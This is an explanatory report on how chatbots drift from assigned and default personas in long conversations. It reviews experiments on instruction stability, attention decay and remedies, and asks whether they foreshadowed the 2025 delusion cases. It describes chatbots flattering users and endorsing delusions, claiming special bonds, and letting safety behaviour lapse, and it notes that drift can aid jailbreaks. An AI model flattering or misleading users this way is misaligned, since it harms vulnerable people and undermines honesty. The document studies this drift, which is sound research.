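# Early measurements of persona drift in long chatbot conversations, and whether they foreshadowed the delusion cases of 2025

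## What can drift in a long conversation

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Persona drift is the gradual movement of a chatbot away from its expected character over a conversation. In 2024 several research groups measured this drift in laboratory conversations. A year later newspapers described people who had spent weeks talking with a chatbot and came to hold false, sometimes frightening beliefs, and OpenAI conceded that its safeguards could weaken in long exchanges. How much the resemblance between the laboratory results and these cases means depends on what changed in each, because several things can change as a conversation lengthens, and they may have different causes.

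### How a chatbot rereads a conversation

A language model carries only text from one reply to the next. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as "stateless", meaning that the programmer's software sends the full conversation history with each new user message. An option still in testing lets Anthropic's servers hold the history for a few minutes between messages so that it need not be resent, but the model still relies on that text. To produce a tenth reply, the model takes in the first nine questions, its own nine answers and the tenth question. According to the guide, programmers can even write some of those earlier answers themselves.

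The chatbot's own answers affect drift as much as the user's messages do. If a chatbot calls an idea brilliant in its third reply, that word is part of the input for every later reply.

Here, a round is one user message plus the chatbot's reply. Sources define "turn" differently. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts each message from either side as a turn, so a round is two turns. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the chatbot in the company's search engine, counts a question and its answer as one turn, so five of its turns equal ten of the paper's.

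A model's context window is all the text it can refer to while writing a reply, including the reply itself. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Windows have grown a great deal. In *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) used a version of GPT-3.5 with a 4,096-token window, which they called large, while Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a million tokens for the company's current main models. Anthropic also warns on that page that accuracy and recall fall as the text grows, an effect it calls "context rot".

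When a conversation outgrows the context window, a chat application may drop the oldest text first or replace the early part with a summary. According to Fortune (2025), one of the conversations behind the 2025 reports ran to more than a million words, too long for even Anthropic's largest window to hold at once. A chatbot can thus lose the start of a conversation entirely. A user would find this hard to distinguish from a different failure, in which the chatbot still has the early text but gives it less weight.

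### Where the persona comes from

Before the user's first message, the window usually contains a system prompt, a text that tells the model how to behave and that the user normally doesn't see. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's website and apps start every conversation with one, which supplies recent information about the company's products and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. A business that builds its own chatbot on someone else's model writes its own system prompt. One example from Li and colleagues is "You are a rockstar programmer who always writes comments".

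An assigned persona is a character or style that the system prompt gives to the model. The term covers more than personality. Li and colleagues tested instructions about the chatbot's character, but also instructions to speak a certain language, answer in a certain format or remember a certain fact. All of these are text at the top of the conversation that the chatbot either follows or doesn't.

A chatbot with no system prompt still has a recognisable manner, which comes from training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how this happens in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents continue. Many documents contain people, real or invented, and to predict what a character in a story will do next, the model has to represent what that character wants and believes. It learns to continue text in the voices of many characters. In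 post-training, the developer gives it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusts the model so that helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies become more likely and harmful ones less so. This draws out and refines one of the many characters. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, are unsure how complete this account is and acknowledge that the general idea is older than their paper.

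The default assistant persona is helpful, cautious and fairly even in tone. It is a tendency rather than a fixed part of the model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured models' internal activity and conclude in *The Assistant Axis* that post-training steers a model toward this persona but "only loosely tethers" it there.

Assigned and default personas may drift for different reasons because they have different origins. An assigned persona is text at the start of the context window, so anything that weakens the influence of that text will also weaken the persona. Training stores the default persona in the model's weights, so if that persona gives way during a conversation, the weakening influence of a system prompt can't be the whole explanation. Commercial products combine the two, since the company's system prompt adds to what training has done.

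### Four things that can change

A chatbot can stop following its assigned persona as a conversation goes on. For example, a chatbot with the system prompt "Always reply in French" may answer in French at first but in English some rounds later. Li and colleagues called this decline instruction drift. They built their test from instructions like this one because a short program can check whether the chatbot followed them, without a human judge.

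A model can drift from its default assistant persona without violating any instruction. In one of the conversations that Lu and colleagues staged, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B first described its purpose as giving assistance and answering questions. Later it wrote to a user who was growing attached to it that it had "never interacted with anyone like you before". No system prompt had instructed it to claim a special relationship, and an assistant in its usual character would not have done so.

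Safety behaviour is what a chatbot does when a conversation turns dangerous, such as refusing to give instructions for self-harm. The standard example of its decline comes from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which describes a user who tells ChatGPT that they intend to kill themselves. The chatbot may at first refer the user to a hotline, as it should, but much later in the conversation it may give a reply that the company's safeguards were meant to prevent. OpenAI attributes this to a weakening of the model's safety training. Li and colleagues had pointed out the year before that safety behaviour can also fail when the safety rules are in the system prompt, because a chatbot that drifts from the prompt drifts from those rules too.

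A chatbot's agreement with the user's beliefs can also drift. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth "sycophancy". Ko and Geiping (2026) report in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that the research literature generally traces it to post-training on human ratings. The best-known example of where it can lead is the case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto. According to Michigan Public (2026), he asked ChatGPT about pi in May 2025, and the chatbot was soon telling him he was creating a new framework for understanding the world.

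Agreement is also the hardest of the four to establish as drift. If a chatbot agrees as readily in its five-hundredth reply as in its first, but the user's claims grow steadily bolder, the end of the transcript will look far worse than the start even though the chatbot's tendency to agree hasn't changed. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, a group that includes several psychiatrists, write that ChatGPT reassured Brooks more than fifty times that his discovery was real. That count alone shows persistence, but not whether ChatGPT gave the fiftieth assurance more readily than the first. Testing that would require putting the same claim to the chatbot early and late in the conversation.

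These changes can happen together. In another conversation staged by Lu and colleagues, Alibaba's model Qwen 3 32B moved away from its default persona as it went from hedging about its own consciousness to telling the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." But the changes don't always occur together. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an angel or a demon, the two roles were about equally far from the default persona, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Moving away from the default persona is therefore a risk, but the size of the risk depends largely on which character the model adopts.

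### What the early studies measured

Most of the early work concerned assigned personas. Li and colleagues gave chatbots system prompts and measured how well they followed them over eight rounds. Frisch and Giulianelli gave copies of GPT-3.5 one of two opposite personalities and checked how much of it remained after a single, one-sided exchange, which is too short to count as a long conversation. Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, are a partial exception. In the first part of their experiment, they assigned no persona. They had pairs of chatbots discuss 36 personal themes and checked whether each model's manner and its answers to psychological questionnaires stayed the same. This comes closer to testing the default persona, but it still measures consistency, and a chatbot can be consistent and wrong, or change its style without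 harming anyone.

The reports of 2025 are mainly about the other three changes, not whether ChatGPT kept to its system prompt. They describe people using an ordinary consumer chatbot that endorsed their false beliefs, took on the voice of a confidant or fellow discoverer, and in some cases failed to respond properly to a crisis. The press often calls the outcome "AI psychosis". The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* points out that this is not a clinical diagnosis, and that the term covers both new delusions and existing ones that deepen with heavy chatbot use. "Delusional spiral" is a more modest name for the conversation itself, a long exchange in which user and chatbot build up a false belief together.

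The term "persona drift" has been applied to two different things. Ko and Geiping define it as movement away from the personality that the provider specified, and they list both Li and colleagues and Lu and colleagues under it. But Li and colleagues studied instructions in a system prompt, while Lu and colleagues studied the default assistant persona, which needs no such instructions. Lu and colleagues make this distinction themselves. They describe the earlier work as a study of personas specified in system prompts, and present as their own addition the idea that the default assistant is also a character from which a model can drift. A reader who sees only the phrase "persona drift" could easily mistake Li and colleagues' 2024 result for an early sign of what happened in 2025.

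The main events fall within three years:

- February 2023: Microsoft limited chats with its new Bing chatbot to five rounds per session. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* recounts some of the replies that preceded the limit, among them one telling a user that he was not happily married.
- February 2024: Li and colleagues, and separately Frisch and Giulianelli, published their studies of assigned personas.
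- December 2024: Choi and colleagues published their comparison of nine models.
- May 2025: Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT ran for three weeks.
- August 2025: Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the *New York Times* analysed the transcript, in an article that Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) summarises. On 26 August OpenAI published its statement that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

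### What "foreshadow" could mean

This report asks whether the drift studies of 2024 foreshadowed the delusion cases of 2025, and whether chatbot companies cited those studies, either before the cases or when explaining them. The second question can be answered from the record, but the first depends on what "drift" means, and people use that word for at least three different claims.

In the strongest sense, a study foreshadowed the delusion cases only if it predicted beforehand that a long conversation with a chatbot could lead a person into a false belief or strengthen one. Li and colleagues warned that a chatbot that has drifted from its safety instructions is easier to "jailbreak", or trick into breaking its rules, and more prone to state falsehoods. Both are real dangers, but neither describes what happened to Brooks.

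A study could also foreshadow a harm without mentioning it, by demonstrating a mechanism that later caused it. An engineer who shows that a type of bolt cracks in the cold has foreshadowed the collapse of a bridge whose bolts failed that way, even if the engineer never mentioned bridges. The mechanism has to be the same in both cases. Showing that both the laboratory chatbots and ChatGPT got worse in longer conversations would not be enough, because the causes could be unrelated. Stronger evidence would be, for example, a finding that a remedy for instruction drift also keeps a chatbot from endorsing a delusion.

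In the weakest sense, the early measurements foreshadowed the delusion cases if they gave a reason to test long conversations. Li and colleagues noted that earlier evaluations of instruction-following had used a single round of question and answer. If a chatbot behaves differently in the eighth round than in the first, such tests miss something, whatever the behaviour is. The drift studies did give a reason to test long conversations, but they were not the first to do so. When Microsoft imposed its limit in February 2023, it wrote that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model".

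## Testing whether a chatbot keeps its instructions

Li and colleagues, six researchers at Harvard and one at Northeastern University, started from anecdotes of chatbots that obeyed a system prompt at first and strayed from it later. Microsoft's 2023 remark had concerned one product, but these researchers wanted a measurement that others could repeat on any chatbot. In February 2024 they released a procedure for measuring this drift, 100 system prompts to use with it, and results for two models.

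### The probe method

A chatbot's early and late replies are hard to compare because a user asks different things at different times. If the system prompt says the chatbot loves tennis and the user asks about taxes, a reply that leaves out tennis doesn't show that the chatbot has lost the instruction. Asking the same question repeatedly avoids this problem, but the chatbot can then copy its previous answer from the conversation.

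Li and colleagues avoided both problems with a procedure in three steps:

1. They gave two copies of one model different system prompts and let them talk to each other, which makes the conversation a self-chat. One copy was the simulated user and the other was the chatbot under test. The simulated user opened with a randomly chosen line, and the conversation ran for eight rounds.
2. They then went back through the transcript. At each round they replaced the simulated user's message with a fixed probe question, left everything before it as it was, and had the tested chatbot answer.
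3. A short program gave this new answer a stability score between 0 and 1. The higher the score, the better the answer obeys the system prompt.

In the paper's notation, the tested chatbot's input at round *i* is the sequence

s_B, a₁, b₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, bᵢ₋₁, p_B

Here s_B is the chatbot's system prompt, each a is a message from the simulated user, each b is one of the chatbot's replies, and p_B is the probe question. The program f_B scores the answer. Answers to earlier probes don't appear in the sequence, so asking the question at round three can't affect the result at round seven.

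The paper illustrates the procedure with one pair of system prompts:

| Element | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Simulated user's system prompt | "You are very happy! Always respond with lots of joy." |
| Tested chatbot's system prompt | "Always reply in French." |
| Opening line | "What's your take on celebrity culture?" |
| Probe question | "What do you do in London as a tourist?" |
| Scoring program | Returns the probability that the reply is in French, using a language-detection library |

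Suppose the tested chatbot answers the London question in French at round one, when its input is just the instruction and the question. It scores close to 1. The conversation about celebrity culture then continues, with the joyful copy presumably writing in English, since its prompt doesn't mention French. By round eight, seven rounds of conversation separate the instruction from the London question. If the chatbot now answers in English, it scores close to 0. The instruction and the question haven't changed, so the difference must come from the conversation in between or from randomness in how a model picks its words. Averaging over many conversations removes most of the randomness.

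The 100 system prompts fall into five categories: multiple-choice answers, the chatbot's character, the format of its answers, facts to remember, and the language it speaks. Many are plain rules, such as answering in exactly ten words. One prompt tells the chatbot that x equals 13, and the probe asks for twice x. Another instructs it to act as a cat that can only meow and purr.

The score measures obedience to the prompt, and some prompts call for bad behaviour. One instructs the chatbot to insult the user, and another forbids it to answer any question correctly. A chatbot that drifts from these prompts becomes more pleasant or more accurate, but its stability score falls.

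### What happened in eight rounds

Li and colleagues ran 200 conversations, each with a random pair of system prompts, on Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B. The average stability score fell over the eight rounds, a drift that they call significant. They plotted the decline but didn't state its size in the text. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k kept to its instructions better, but its score still dropped by 10%.

The averages fell gradually, but individual chatbots may have stopped following their instructions suddenly. A reply is usually either in French or not. If some chatbots stop using French at round three and others at round six, the average will fall gradually even though each change was sudden. A 10% drop could therefore mean slightly worse obedience in every conversation or complete failure in a small share of them. The difference matters to someone relying on a safety rule in a system prompt.

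In a side experiment, Li and colleagues checked whether the tested chatbot was adopting the other speaker's instructions as it lost its own. They asked it the simulated user's probe question and scored the answer with the simulated user's scoring program, which in the example means scoring the French-speaking chatbot's answer for joy. To the researchers' surprise, these scores rose as the conversation went on. The tested chatbot never received the simulated user's system prompt, so it can only have picked up the behaviour from the simulated user's messages.

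This result is the paper's closest parallel to the cases of 2025, in which chatbots seemed to adopt their users' way of seeing things. The resemblance is limited because the chatbot here adopted rules and manners rather than beliefs. Matching some of these is also ordinary courtesy. For example, if the chatbot answered in the language the other speaker was using, this test would count that as adopting the other speaker's instruction.

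The simulated users' odd instructions could also have caused the drift. A chatbot told to speak French might stop when its partner has been told to be rude, but continue with an ordinary user. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the LLaMA test with an empty system prompt for the simulated user, which left that copy with its default assistant persona. The chatbot still drifted, so the odd instructions can't have been the only cause. But the simulated user was still a copy of LLaMA, so this control can't show whether a person would have the same effect. The researchers describe the use of a language model in place of a user as a key assumption.

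The benchmark is also limited by what it tests. Its rules can be scored by a short program, which makes it cheap to run and exactly repeatable, but no comparable program can detect whether a reply encourages a false belief. The conversations last only eight rounds, and only two models were tested, both from 2023.

### From "persona drift" to "instruction stability"

The first version of the paper was titled *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*. By July 2024, when the Harvard group's page listed it for the Conference on Language Modeling, the title used "instruction (in)stability" instead of "persona drift", and the abstract described "two instructed chatbots" instead of February's "two personalized chatbots". The public code kept the name persona_drift.

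The later title is more accurate because Li and colleagues used "persona" in the first version for any specific and coherent behaviour, even a rule to answer in haiku. Character is only one of the benchmark's five categories. The new title therefore states a narrower claim, which makes the study look less like a forecast of the 2025 cases.

### What the researchers wrote about safety

Li and colleagues presented their result as a safety matter. They reported that a chatbot gradually adopts the other speaker's instructions, and wrote that this could "potentially be exploited by adversarial attacks" and raised serious safety concerns. In the conclusion they called measuring and preventing drift "an important step in ensuring AI safety and reliability". They also suggested that their remedy for drift, a change to how the model distributes its attention, might help prevent jailbreaking.

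These remarks, like the warning about jailbreaks and falsehoods described earlier, don't mention delusions, emotional dependence or users' mental health. They concern attackers, users who deliberately steer the chatbot away from its instructions. Drift could hurt the business or programmer who wrote the system prompt, and the conclusion describes it primarily as a potential problem for prompt engineering, the craft of writing such prompts.

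A sincere user could have the same effect as an attacker. Someone who writes with growing excitement about a discovery fills the conversation with that excitement, even if they don't mean to influence the chatbot. The adoption result gave some reason to worry about this in 2024, but Li and colleagues didn't draw that conclusion or test it.

### Longer tests on newer models

Later researchers have tested longer conversations and newer models. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives a simple example of the failure they study. A user asks a chatbot to begin every response with the letter r. The chatbot does so in round one, but not in round four or round ten.

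Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, measured such failures on a much larger scale. They collected 1,446 instructions that real users had given to chatbots, such as to make all responses snarky, and used them to build 1,400 conversations of 50 rounds each. They had another language model judge whether each reply complied, instead of writing a program to check each instruction. When they tested this judge on answers whose correct verdict they knew, it was right about 94% of the time.

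Across the eleven models tested, compliance with a single instruction given in the first round fell by an average of 26% by the fiftieth. It fell by 38% when the user gave three instructions at once, and by 63% when the user gave up to three one after another. For the best model overall, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compliance fell by at most 12% in the easier versions of the test but by 40% when instructions accumulated.

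Part of this decline could be due to missing instructions, because Canaverde and colleagues cut off earlier text whenever a conversation outgrew a model's context window. One version of the test avoided this problem. The user added or replaced instructions at random points, and every instruction in force had appeared within the previous 15 rounds. Average compliance still fell by 27%, so models must also be failing to follow instructions that are still in their context window.

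The decline in compliance is reversible, so a long conversation evidently doesn't leave a model unable to follow instructions. When the user replaced an old instruction with a new one, compliance returned to roughly its first-round level, though it then tended to fall faster than before. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes a similar recovery in models that must satisfy many requirements at once, where repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to between 90% and 100%.

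In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and Vanderbilt University, looked for the part of a conversation that makes a chatbot stop following its instructions. They assembled transcripts of up to 50 rounds from existing questions, answers and dialogues, rather than letting two models talk. Each transcript began with an instruction such as "Respond in bullet points". They edited the chatbot's earlier replies so that all of them followed the instruction in some transcripts and all of them broke it in others. The model under test wrote only the last reply.

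All four models, from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 families, usually followed the instruction when the earlier replies in the conversation had followed it, but did so far less often when those replies had not. The two smaller models matched the earlier replies even when the conversation didn't include the instruction, so they were imitating what appeared to be the chatbot's own past behavior.

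A single lapse could start a decline. In a further experiment, the model continued a conversation in which every earlier reply had obeyed the instruction except the last, five rounds before the end. Gemma 2 27B obeyed in 74% of final replies in 10-round conversations, but only 32% in 50-round ones. For style rules alone, compliance fell from 84% to under 2%. Restating the instruction after each lapse raised overall compliance in the 50-round conversations to 76%. Compliance by the smaller Gemma 7B did not decline with length, staying between 55% and 58%.

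For the delusion cases, this finding may matter more than the decline. If a chatbot models its replies on its earlier ones, one extravagant compliment makes the next more likely, even if the system prompt loses none of its influence. But Robinette and colleagues tested bullet points and forbidden words, not compliments. They also put all instructions in user messages, as did Canaverde and colleagues, so neither study measures obedience to a system prompt. Robinette and colleagues present their work as the first on instruction-following in long multi-turn conversations, and they don't cite Li and colleagues.

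In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) kept the probe from the 2024 method but did not require a rule that a program could check. They gave one chatbot the persona of a client seeking advice and asked it about its concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and at intervals during it. A separate model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the first embedding and a later one, so two answers with the same meaning give a drift of 0.

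This makes it possible to measure drift in personas that no simple rule could capture, but the measure can't distinguish a fault from a reasonable change. For example, if a client starts out anxious and feels calmer after good advice, their answer about their emotions changes, and that counts as drift.

Luo and Laban also studied "echoing", in which one chatbot gradually mirrors the other. When they presented every message in each model's conversation history as either its own or its partner's, drift declined and human checkers found no echoing. Some of the mirroring in self-chats may therefore come from models confusing their own messages with their partner's, which is less likely in an ordinary chat between a person and a chatbot. This may not undermine the adoption result of 2024, because Li and colleagues had already arranged the history from the tested chatbot's point of view.

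The most recent test of assigned personas used much more capable models. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with symptoms of ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation lasted 14 rounds. At seven points, four language models rated the latest messages on a clinical questionnaire scored from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so most of the assigned symptoms had disappeared from the conversation.

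Reminders slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Repeating the full persona description slowed it by 35% to 38%, and a short note to remember the persona slowed it by 22% to 27%. Adding a second model that told the student which symptoms to show more or less of slowed it by 87%. But that model used the same questionnaire that produced the final scores, so the improvement may partly reflect guidance on how to answer it. Leins and colleagues contrast the steady decline with a 2025 study by Vardhan Dongre and others, in which drift levelled off. They suggest that a partner with a task to complete may keep reminding the chatbot of its goal, while the friend in their scenario never restated the persona.

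Leins and colleagues left out default personas and personas with mild symptoms because earlier work had found negligible drift in them. They also cite a 2024 test in which models that forgot a user's instructions eventually returned to their default responses. Both observations suggest that a chatbot losing an assigned persona often returns to its ordinary manner, although Li and colleagues found that it can instead adopt the other speaker's persona. In the conversations reported in 2025, the chatbots drifted away from their ordinary manner.

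## Why instructions lose their hold

In the 2024 drift test, the chatbot followed its system prompt less and less, even though the prompt was at the top of its input in every round. Li and colleagues looked for the cause in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one a language model produces.

### The prompt's share of attention

To produce a token, the model gives a weight to every token already in its context window. The weights add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. The model then blends the information stored at those tokens in proportion to the weights. It does this in many components called attention heads, each of which computes its own weights.

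Li and colleagues measured how much of this weight went to the system prompt. Let |s_B| be the length of the prompt in tokens, and let α(t, i) be the weight that a head gives to token *i* when the window holds *t* tokens. The prompt's share is then

π(t) = α(t, 1) + α(t, 2) + … + α(t, |s_B|)

A π of 0.3 means that 30% of that head's attention goes to the system prompt.

We would expect π to fall simply because the text gets longer. If a head spread its attention evenly, the prompt's share would be the prompt's length divided by the length of the whole text. A 100-token prompt would get 20% of the attention at 500 tokens and 10% at 1,000. The share would fall smoothly, even while the chatbot was writing, regardless of who had written the other tokens.

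Li and colleagues generated 12 conversations with LLaMA2-7B and tracked π in one attention head. π stayed almost constant within each reply, even as the reply grew longer, but dropped sharply between replies, after the simulated user had spoken again. The researchers called the overall decline "attention decay" and concluded that it is a problem peculiar to chatbots. A model that only continues its own text is in effect writing one very long reply, so its π should stay almost constant.

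That conclusion may not hold for other models or other attention heads. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) averages attention across a model's last layer and describes attention to the prompt as decaying during a single long piece of writing. The plateaus could therefore be specific to the one head that Li and colleagues plotted. They also measured how well LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 followed instructions, but measured attention in the much smaller 7B model, so they didn't show both declines in the same model.

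### The cone model

Li and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation for the plateaus and drops. A model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. Earlier research had found that these arrows tend to point in similar directions, within a narrow cone.

Suppose that the arrows of the system prompt all lie in one such cone. Attention adds arrows together using positive weights, and any such sum of arrows from a convex cone stays inside it. If the model's other operations don't push arrows out, the first token of the reply also lies in the cone, or very close to it. The same reasoning applies to every later token in the reply. The chatbot's own writing therefore leaves the cone unchanged, which would explain the plateau.

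The user's words come from outside the model and can point outside the cone, so the cone has to widen to include them. The researchers proved that if user tokens pointed in random directions, the cone would almost certainly fill the whole space after slightly more than 4D of them, where D is the number of dimensions. In LLaMA2-70B, D is 8,192, so the result applies only after about 33,000 user tokens. That is eight times the model's context window, so the result can't explain a drift that appears within eight rounds.

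A further result covers smaller expansions. If the prompt's cone has d₁ dimensions and the cone of the whole conversation has d₂, the ratio of their volumes is at most of the order of

ε^(d₂ − d₁)

where ε is a small number that says how far an arrow may stray from the cone and still count as inside. With ε at 0.1, three extra dimensions would shrink the ratio about a thousandfold, leaving constant factors aside. The prompt's cone can thus become a tiny part of the total long before the conversation fills the space.

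The model is heavily simplified. It leaves out the parts that process each token separately, and it feeds the network's final internal state back in as the next token, whereas a real chatbot would first choose a word. It also assumes that the attention matrices keep arrows inside the cone. The quantity that shrinks is a volume, which only resembles π. Li and colleagues call the model idealised and acknowledge that real user messages aren't random directions. Their argument shows that simple geometry could produce plateaus and drops, but they didn't check whether it does in LLaMA2.

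The attention explanation also implies that the chatbot's own words do almost no harm, which fits poorly with the finding by Robinette and colleagues that chatbots imitate their own earlier lapses. Both could be right if attention is only part of the cause, since a chatbot could imitate a bad reply even if that reply didn't reduce the prompt's share of attention.

### Three remedies and what they cost

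If low attention to the prompt causes drift, raising it should help. Li and colleagues compared three remedies on LLaMA2-chat-70B.

The simplest remedy for drift is system prompt repetition, in which the software inserts the system prompt again before some or all of the user's messages. Each copy takes up space in the context window.

Classifier-free guidance, a method from earlier research, runs the model once with the system prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

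log p̂ = log p₀ + α (log p₁ − log p₀)

Here p₀ is the probability of a word without the prompt, p₁ is its probability with the prompt, and α is the strength of the effect (a different α from the one in the attention weights). At α = 1 the prompt has its usual effect. If the instruction to speak French makes "bonjour" three times as likely, α = 2 makes it nine times as likely, before the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

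Split-softmax, the researchers' own method, changes attention directly. In every head, it replaces π, the prompt's share of attention, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. If the share has fallen to 0.1 and k is 0.5, the new share is the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32. Each prompt token's weight roughly triples, and every other token loses about a quarter of its weight so that the total remains 1. With the same k, a share of 0.5 would rise only to 0.71, so the boost is proportionally larger where the prompt has lost more attention. Setting k to 1 changes nothing, while setting it to 0 would give the prompt all the attention and the rest of the conversation none. Split-softmax requires no retraining, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use it.

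All three remedies reduced the chatbot's general ability, which the researchers measured by asking it questions partway through a conversation from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The more strongly they applied a remedy, the better the chatbot obeyed its system prompt and the worse it did on MMLU, so they compared the remedies at equal losses on MMLU. Split-softmax's stability scores matched or exceeded those of the other two. To save computing time, they ran this comparison on only five system prompts, in 20 pairings.

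The ranking also changed during the conversation. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly in later ones. Split-softmax did better than repetition near the start but worse near the end. Since drift is a problem in later rounds, this result favors repetition, which is also the simplest remedy. Its main drawback was that it took up space in the context window, which matters much less now that context windows are much larger.

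Li and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B gave the system prompt a larger share of its attention after training on human feedback, though that share still declined over the conversation. They took this as evidence that such training helps against drift but can't eliminate it. However, the comparison measured attention, not whether the model followed the prompt. The increase may not be due entirely to human feedback, because Meta's chat training also used Ghost Attention, a technique for keeping a model following an instruction over several rounds.

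*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) refines the idea of boosting attention. It describes instructions and conversation as competing to influence the reply, and proposes adding a constant to the instruction's attention scores in every layer and head. Across 15 tasks, this matched or beat prompting and earlier attention methods. The trade-off remains, since too large a boost suppresses parts of the conversation that the model needs for a good answer. The method also needs instruction text to boost, so it can't help a chatbot that drifts without a system prompt.

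### Forgetting or not following

Li and colleagues wrote that their observation showed "merely the co-occurrence" of instruction drift and attention decay, and they offered the causal link as a hypothesis. The success of split-softmax makes the hypothesis more plausible but doesn't prove it, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

A model may drift from an instruction it can still retrieve, so forgetting, though a simpler explanation, may not account for the drift. Han (2025), in *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?*, tested this with about 1,100 conversations in which the right answer often depends on something the user said earlier. In one task, the user asks the chatbot to keep a piece of information private, then requests an email in which it would be natural to mention it. GPT-4o's scores fell as the number of rounds grew in five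 of the nine kinds of task, but it could usually repeat an earlier instruction when asked. Its answers averaged 0.821 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which 1 is a perfect match, and 61% of them were perfect.

Assigned personas show a similar split. Leins and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models still answered in keeping with their persona when questioned directly, but their spontaneous behaviour in conversation drifted away from it.

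These results are evidence against lost information but not against attention decay, because asking the model to repeat the third instruction points it to that instruction in a way that asking for an email doesn't. Han blames attention. In two conversations where a Llama 3.2 model failed, it gave little weight to earlier messages, including the request for secrecy, and most of its weight to the latest one. Two failures are too few to show how often this happens, and without similar conversations where the model succeeded, they can't show that attention caused the failures.

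Yan, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *RefuteBench 2.0*, found a similar pattern with corrections, such as a user's request to make a translation more formal. Models followed a new correction well at first but less well later. On translation, GPT-4o's compliance with a lasting correction fell from 4.69 to 4.04 on a five-point scale after three unrelated requests. The researchers also mapped attention in Qwen 2.5 7B, using one randomly chosen conversation for each task. By the last rounds, the first correction received almost no attention, but the system prompt still received a great deal, which is the opposite of what the 2024 hypothesis would suggest.

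That map may overstate the system prompt's influence for two reasons. Yan and colleagues plotted the highest weight from any head in any layer, so a single head attending mainly to the beginning of the text would make the system prompt look important. Many models also put heavy weight on the first tokens regardless of content, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. Xiang (2026) argues in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* that sinks attract weight without carrying information about the particular prompt, which makes attention weights alone a misleading guide to influence. This objection also applies to π.

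Xiang therefore measured the prompt's influence inside the network instead. He gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text. Because the later text was identical, any remaining difference in the model's internal state had to come from the prompts. In trained models, this difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the length of the text after the prompt and α is between 0.55 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, making the text ten times as long reduces the difference to about a quarter.

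Raising the prompt's attention scores enough to cancel its dilution removed or even reversed this fading, at least in a model early in its training. This is causal evidence, because the experiment changed attention but not the text. However, it concerns the model's internal state, and the effect on behaviour was less clear. A mild boost that grew with the length of the text made models follow instructions better, but it also made them echo the instruction in their answers. In conversations of several rounds, the growing boost tended to improve instruction-following, but no more than a constant boost of the same average size. If the prompt's shrinking share of attention were the specific fault, the growing boost should have worked better. So extra attention to an instruction seems to help in general, whether or not it offsets a decline.

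Xiang also suggests that in a long conversation, a prompt keeps its influence mainly through the text it has already produced. After ten rounds, a chatbot told to speak French has ten French replies in its context window, and these can keep it speaking French even if the instruction itself has little influence left. This would explain why a single lapse did so much damage in the 50-round transcripts of Robinette and colleagues. When the instruction is weak and the latest reply breaks it, less remains to return the chatbot to the instructed behavior.

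Another explanation is that models register the instruction but can't keep following it when it conflicts with a habit. In 2026 Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan tested this with the Stroop task, in which a person sees colour words in mismatched ink and has to name the ink colour. According to *AI fails classic attention test*, a press release from PNAS Nexus, which published the work, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of five mismatched words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to twenty words but fell to 24% at forty. The newer GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 showed similar declines.

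In one trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a ten-word list with no instructions and recognised the Stroop task by itself, but still got three of the ten colours wrong. In their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, Patel, Wang and Fan attribute the collapse to a "failure to up-regulate control" as interference grows. People concentrate harder when a distraction gets stronger, and the researchers argue that the attention mechanism in language models has no equivalent.

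In a chatbot, this would mean that a long conversation keeps adding material that competes with the system prompt, while the model does nothing to compensate. But the test used lists of coloured words rather than conversations, and part of the collapse might come from trouble matching colours to words in a crowded image. The models' excellent scores on lists with matching ink don't rule this out, because a model can answer those correctly just by reading the words.

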